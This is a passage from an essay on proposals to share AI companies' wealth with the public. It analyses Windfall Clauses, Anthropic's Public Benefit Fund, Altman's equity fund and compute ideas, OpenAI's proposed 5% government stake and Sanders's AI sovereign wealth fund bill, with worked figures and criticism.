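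When the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so disaster follows 60% of the time. If the winner must give away half the prize, and companies consider the donation 20% as bad as disaster, losing matters less because part of the prize goes to causes that the loser also values. This effectively lowers enmity to 0.28 and raises safety to 0.72. The winner's expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to 0.65, because the lower risk of disaster outweighs the loss from donating.

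In the model, companies often gain by pledging the entire windfall, and they gain most when the race is most dangerous, for instance when there are many competitors. Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. The researchers assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that there is a single winner and that the winner pays what it owes.

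These results support the 2020 proposal less than they first appear to. Under its brackets, a company would donate only about a tenth of a $5 trillion profit, and pledging a tenth would raise safety in the example above only from 0.40 to 0.44. The finding about withdrawal is also shaky. A leader whose lead exceeds its enmity would choose full safety anyway, so the clause only costs it money. Under the model's assumptions, the leader is in that position in about 56% of races in the paper's standard case of two companies. In addition, every company in the model values the donation equally whoever wins, whereas Larks worries that executives would like their own fund and detest a rival's.

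### No signatures so far

No AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. The closest thing is a plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026. If stockholders approve, Anthropic will commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the company grew tenfold, the fund could hold 15% of the shares if each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, or 41% if each is measured as half the baseline.

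Like the clause, the plan gives away a larger share as the company becomes more valuable, but it would begin without requiring record profits. Anthropic also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which answers part of Larks's objection. But the increases are at the board's discretion, and the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says this form lets it choose between grants to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups. It also gives Anthropic control of the fund, so the fund is very unlikely to sue Anthropic for the money. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would benefit.

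The idea of a trust for everyone has become a project of its own, also called the Windfall Trust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes the project's goal as a fund in which everyone born on Earth would have a share. In *Windfall Trust*, a Foresight Institute talk, Anna Yelizarova described a plan to pay a basic income to the poorest people first and then gradually raise the minimum for everyone. The project also needs a company willing to sign, and at the time of the talk it was still working out the legal questions, how to govern the trust and how to get money to people.

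## Shares and computing power for citizens: Altman's proposals and the public wealth fund

In 2021, Altman proposed a tax, which, unlike a Windfall Clause, would not require companies' agreement. He has since suggested giving people computing power instead of cash. OpenAI's 2026 principles left most of the work of distributing money to governments, and that year the company reportedly discussed giving some of its own shares to the US government.

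### The American Equity Fund

In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicts that software will do more and more of the work people now do, which would move power from labour to capital. A tax on wages would then raise less money, so he would tax companies and land instead. Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. Private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Both taxes would go into an American Equity Fund, which would pay every citizen over 18 once a year in a mixture of dollars and shares.

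Altman prefers shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, postpone them or move them abroad. A company could also pay by issuing new shares instead of spending cash. This would reduce the original owners' stake to about 78% of the company after ten years and about half after 27.

Altman estimates that each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. He starts with $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, assumes that both double, and subtracts 15% because the taxes would make them less attractive to own. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5% of it is $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 per adult. About $8,500 of this comes from companies and $5,100 from land. Ignoring any shares they held, a couple would receive more than they paid in tax unless they owned land worth more than about $1.1 million.

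The growth assumption has held up so far. US listed companies were worth nearly $70 trillion at the end of 2025, about where a steady doubling would have put them. The assumed 15% fall in value is much harder to defend, and Altman calls it reasonable without deriving it. A share that costs $100 might pay its owner $4 a year, on top of any growth. If the owner must also give up 2.5% of the share's value every year, the price has to fall to about $62 to give a buyer the same return. If companies and land both fell by that proportion, the payment would be about $9,800. Prices might fall less if investors had nowhere better to put their money.

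The timing is also a problem. To soften the shock, Altman would apply the full 2.5% only once the economy had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. He notes that growth of that size took 13 years up to 2019. At that pace, the full rate would arrive three years too late for his estimate, so the $13,500 depends on AI speeding up growth.

The land tax faces a legal obstacle too. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on land is the standard example. A flat national rate would therefore probably need a constitutional amendment. Altman does suggest an amendment, but its purpose is to stop people from repeatedly voting themselves more money.

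The essay proposes a law and commits OpenAI to nothing. Such a law would bind OpenAI more firmly than any of the company's own pledges, because the government could collect the tax without the company's consent and only Congress could repeal it. At its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would owe about $21 billion a year. Altman would allow large private companies to build up the tax debt for a limited number of years until they went public.

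### A slice of a computer

On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might look more like "Universal Basic Compute" than a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone), according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. Each person would get a slice of the computing capacity that runs GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He did not say who would provide this computing capacity.

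The holder of a slice of computing power would probably have a right to a certain amount of work by the model, without owning the chips or any part of OpenAI. The slice would be worth only what someone will pay for AI work at the time, whereas a share in the company pays out from everything it sells, including later models. If AI replaces workers, the slice could be better than a fixed cash payment, since employers would then spend on computing power what they used to spend on wages, and the cash payment would not rise with that demand.

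Suppose a tenant's rent is $1,200 a month and their slice sells for exactly that (both figures are invented). If the slice is a fixed amount of work and the price of AI work halves every year, it sells for $600 a month after one year and $300 after two. A price cut like the 80% one OpenAI made on a smaller model in July would immediately reduce the original $1,200 to $240. The rent would not fall as fast, because housing depends heavily on land, which chips do not make cheaper. If the slice is instead a fixed percentage of the system, and the system's capacity doubles each time the price halves, the tenant still gets $1,200. The word "slice" suggests a percentage, but a percentage of GPT-7 would lose much of its value when GPT-8 appeared, unless the right carried over to the new model.

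Selling the computing power would also be difficult, because millions of people who needed cash for rent would be competing with OpenAI, which could undercut them. TechSpot doubted that many people would welcome computing power in place of monthly cash. One Slashdot reader compared the idea to the farm lobby's support for food aid, since it would guarantee a chatbot supplier a market. Weeks warns in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that compute credits could make citizens dependent on companies. For example, OpenAI could forbid resale in its terms of service.

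Cash avoids nearly all of this, and anyone who wants computing power can buy it. In a severe shortage, however, companies might reserve their best systems for large customers, and a guaranteed allotment would be worth having.

Altman had already helped to test cash payments by putting $14 million into a study by the nonprofit OpenResearch. The study gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. In 2024 the researchers reported that the larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and labour market participation by about two percentage points. These effects are modest, but the trial could not test what people would do if their jobs no longer existed.

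JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* quotes Altman as telling The Atlantic that he no longer believes in universal basic income "as much as I once did". He now prefers collective ownership, and Weeks quotes him as saying this "could be in compute or in equities or something else".

### From a policy paper to an offer of 5%

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use their products, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from. Altman's 2021 essay specified a tax rate, who would pay it and who would receive the money, while OpenAI's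 paper specifies only the recipients.

OpenAI describes the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory" on the paper's web page, and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treats the paper as marketing by a company under pressure from competitors and an upcoming stock market listing. Gardels also suspects self-interest, but considers the paper more comprehensive than anything politicians had produced. Both could be right. In June, Altman and Pachocki warned against a future in which a few institutions control "most of the upside", but their plan mentions neither a fund nor shares.

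President Trump liked the idea of a public stake, which Altman had been pressing on the administration for about a year. "It would make 'em rich," Trump told reporters in early June, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). On 2 July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a 5% stake. Under the proposal described in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), each leading US AI company would put 5% of its shares into a government fund similar to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At its full rate, the tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have taken about the same share of OpenAI in its first two years.

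Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks "very preliminary". One option was to put the shares into Trump accounts, investment accounts for children, whereas the American Equity Fund would have paid only adults. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether rival companies would join. Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement by early December 2026, though they may still be talking in private.

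OpenAI owes nothing under this proposal unless it signs an agreement or Congress passes a law. Once it had transferred the shares, it could not take them back. The government could still sell them, and Congress could change who received the money.

### What the stakes would be worth

Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much, and would make it compulsory. On 18 June he released the text of the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which is not law. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reports that the tax would cover AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. An independent commission would manage the fund, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

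A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion, or about 16 times OpenAI's valuation, so the estimate must include technology giants as well as specialist AI companies. The table divides each stake among about 270 million US adults and assumes a fund could pay out 4% of its value each year.

| Stake | Total value | Per US adult | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $158 | $6 |
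| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $1,578 | $63 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,600 | $104 |
| 50% of all those companies | $7 trillion | $25,900 | $1,040 |

These figures overstate the value of the larger stakes, because share prices would fall if investors expected Congress to take half of a company. The Center Square reports that the bill could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Paying that much to everyone, including children, would require a payout of nearly 5%.

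Six dollars a year would not replace anyone's wages. For a 5% stake in OpenAI alone to pay each adult $1,000 a year, the company would have to be worth about $135 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in 2025, but its fund holds more than $100,000 for each resident. The 5% offer is closer to insurance against AI companies becoming enormously valuable than to an income people could live on.

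Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts more weight on ordinary taxation. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argues for progressive taxes, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies. He tells billionaires that they will end up with a badly designed tax if they do not support a well-designed one. Such a tax would give the public money but no ownership or votes.

### The case for public ownership

Sanders's moral argument is that the public should own part of what AI companies have built, because the companies built it from knowledge that belongs to everyone and from writing and art that millions of other people made. This supports some payment, but it does not show that the right share is 50%, or that only Americans should get it, since people all over the world wrote the text that the models learned from.

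Gardels argues that if machines do more of the work, more income will go to their owners. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of equities, so most people would lose wages without gaining much from the rise in profits. Shares would automatically give them part of the gain, without anyone having to predict its size.

A tax on profits can achieve some of the same goals as giving the public shares. Raising the federal corporate tax rate from 21% to 25% would cost a company about as much as giving away 5% of its shares, provided that it reported its profits in the United States. Shares work better when profits are years away, as they may be at a company that spends heavily on growth. The share price already reflects the profits investors expect, so the public could hold something of value before a profit tax had collected anything.

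Politicians may be able to cut a public fund's dividend as they can a welfare payment, even though ownership seems more secure. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for the state's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto, so residents had no enforceable right to the full amount. Shares in people's own accounts would be harder for a government to take back, though people short of money might sell them early. Altman would forbid citizens from selling or borrowing against their future payments from his fund.

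### What OpenAI might get in return

The offer became public only days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* points out. The White House had asked the company to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI was therefore discussing a $42.6 billion gift with a government that was restricting its sales. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) also links the talks to rising political pressure.

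Five years earlier, Altman had already proposed giving citizens shares in large companies, so he did not invent the idea for this dispute. But officials might treat a generous company more gently, whatever its motives. A law that took the same percentage from every AI company would largely remove this problem, because no company could claim credit for paying. That is an argument for Sanders's approach, even for people who think 50% is far too high.

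The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is an imperfect precedent for one in OpenAI. Washington paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of Intel. The money came from an existing grant programme, according to a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Intel was arguably struggling and needed support. OpenAI would apparently be giving its shares away, so it is reasonable to ask what it would expect in return.

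OpenAI might expect a public stake to make a government rescue more likely. If millions of voters received dividends from AI companies, politicians would have another reason to save those companies in a crash. Futurism objects that a public wealth fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. The fund in OpenAI's April paper would invest in many kinds of firm, which partly answers this objection. The fund discussed in the July talks would start with only AI shares and would have to sell some to diversify. Still, a $42.6 billion stake is small compared with the jobs and loans that would be at risk if OpenAI failed, and a government would be under pressure to prevent those losses with or without a stake.

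Critics also see a conflict between OpenAI's support for a public fund and its lobbying. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state AI laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation. Neither effort concerned taxes or shares, so OpenAI can consistently want both light regulation and a public fund. But Congress would have to take money or shares from AI companies, and helping to elect politicians friendlier to the industry makes that less likely. OpenAI could answer the critics by campaigning for a bill that includes a tax rate.

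### A regulator that owns shares

Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of the company's models. If holding back a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, or $16 per adult, which is unlikely to sway a government that spends trillions of dollars a year. If restrictions across the industry cut the value of Sanders's fund by a tenth, voters would notice the loss of $700 billion, or about $2,600 per adult.

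The government already has a similar interest in company profits through corporate tax, and it regulates banks and drug companies whose profits it taxes. It could also hold shares without votes and let independent trustees manage them. Sanders wants voting shares, because he thinks the public "must have the ability to slow [AI] down". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) objects to the voting shares and to the government's power to block corporate decisions. An administration could use that power to delay an unsafe model, but also to punish a company that had criticised it. How the power was used would depend largely on whether a president could dismiss the commissioners.

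Analysts quoted by The Center Square warn that the bill would weaken American AI companies against foreign rivals and drive them abroad. Altman's essay suggests basing the tax on how much of a company's revenue comes from the United States, wherever it has its headquarters, which would partly address the second worry. But a company that had lost half its shares to the tax could still struggle to raise money from investors who feared another one. Sanders says the tax would happen only once, but a later Congress could pass a second one.

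### People outside the United States

OpenAI's Charter promises benefits for all of humanity, but a fund for US citizens would cover only about 4% of the world's population. It would pay nothing to a translator in Nairobi who lost her work to ChatGPT. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's April paper deals mostly with the United States, although the paper says that solutions "must ultimately be global".

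One reply is that a national fund is a start, and that Congress answers to American voters. Other governments can tax what AI companies sell inside their borders, as several European countries already do with some digital services. But a poor country with few paying customers would collect little, even if many of its people had lost their jobs to AI. It could not easily demand shares in an American company either.

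Sharing the 5% stake equally among everyone in the world would give each person a one-time payment of about $5. The money would help more if it went only to the poorest, but Congress would have to approve spending it abroad. Neither a Windfall Clause nor the OpenAI Foundation would need that approval. The foundation can make grants in any country and already owns about five times as much of OpenAI as the government would get.
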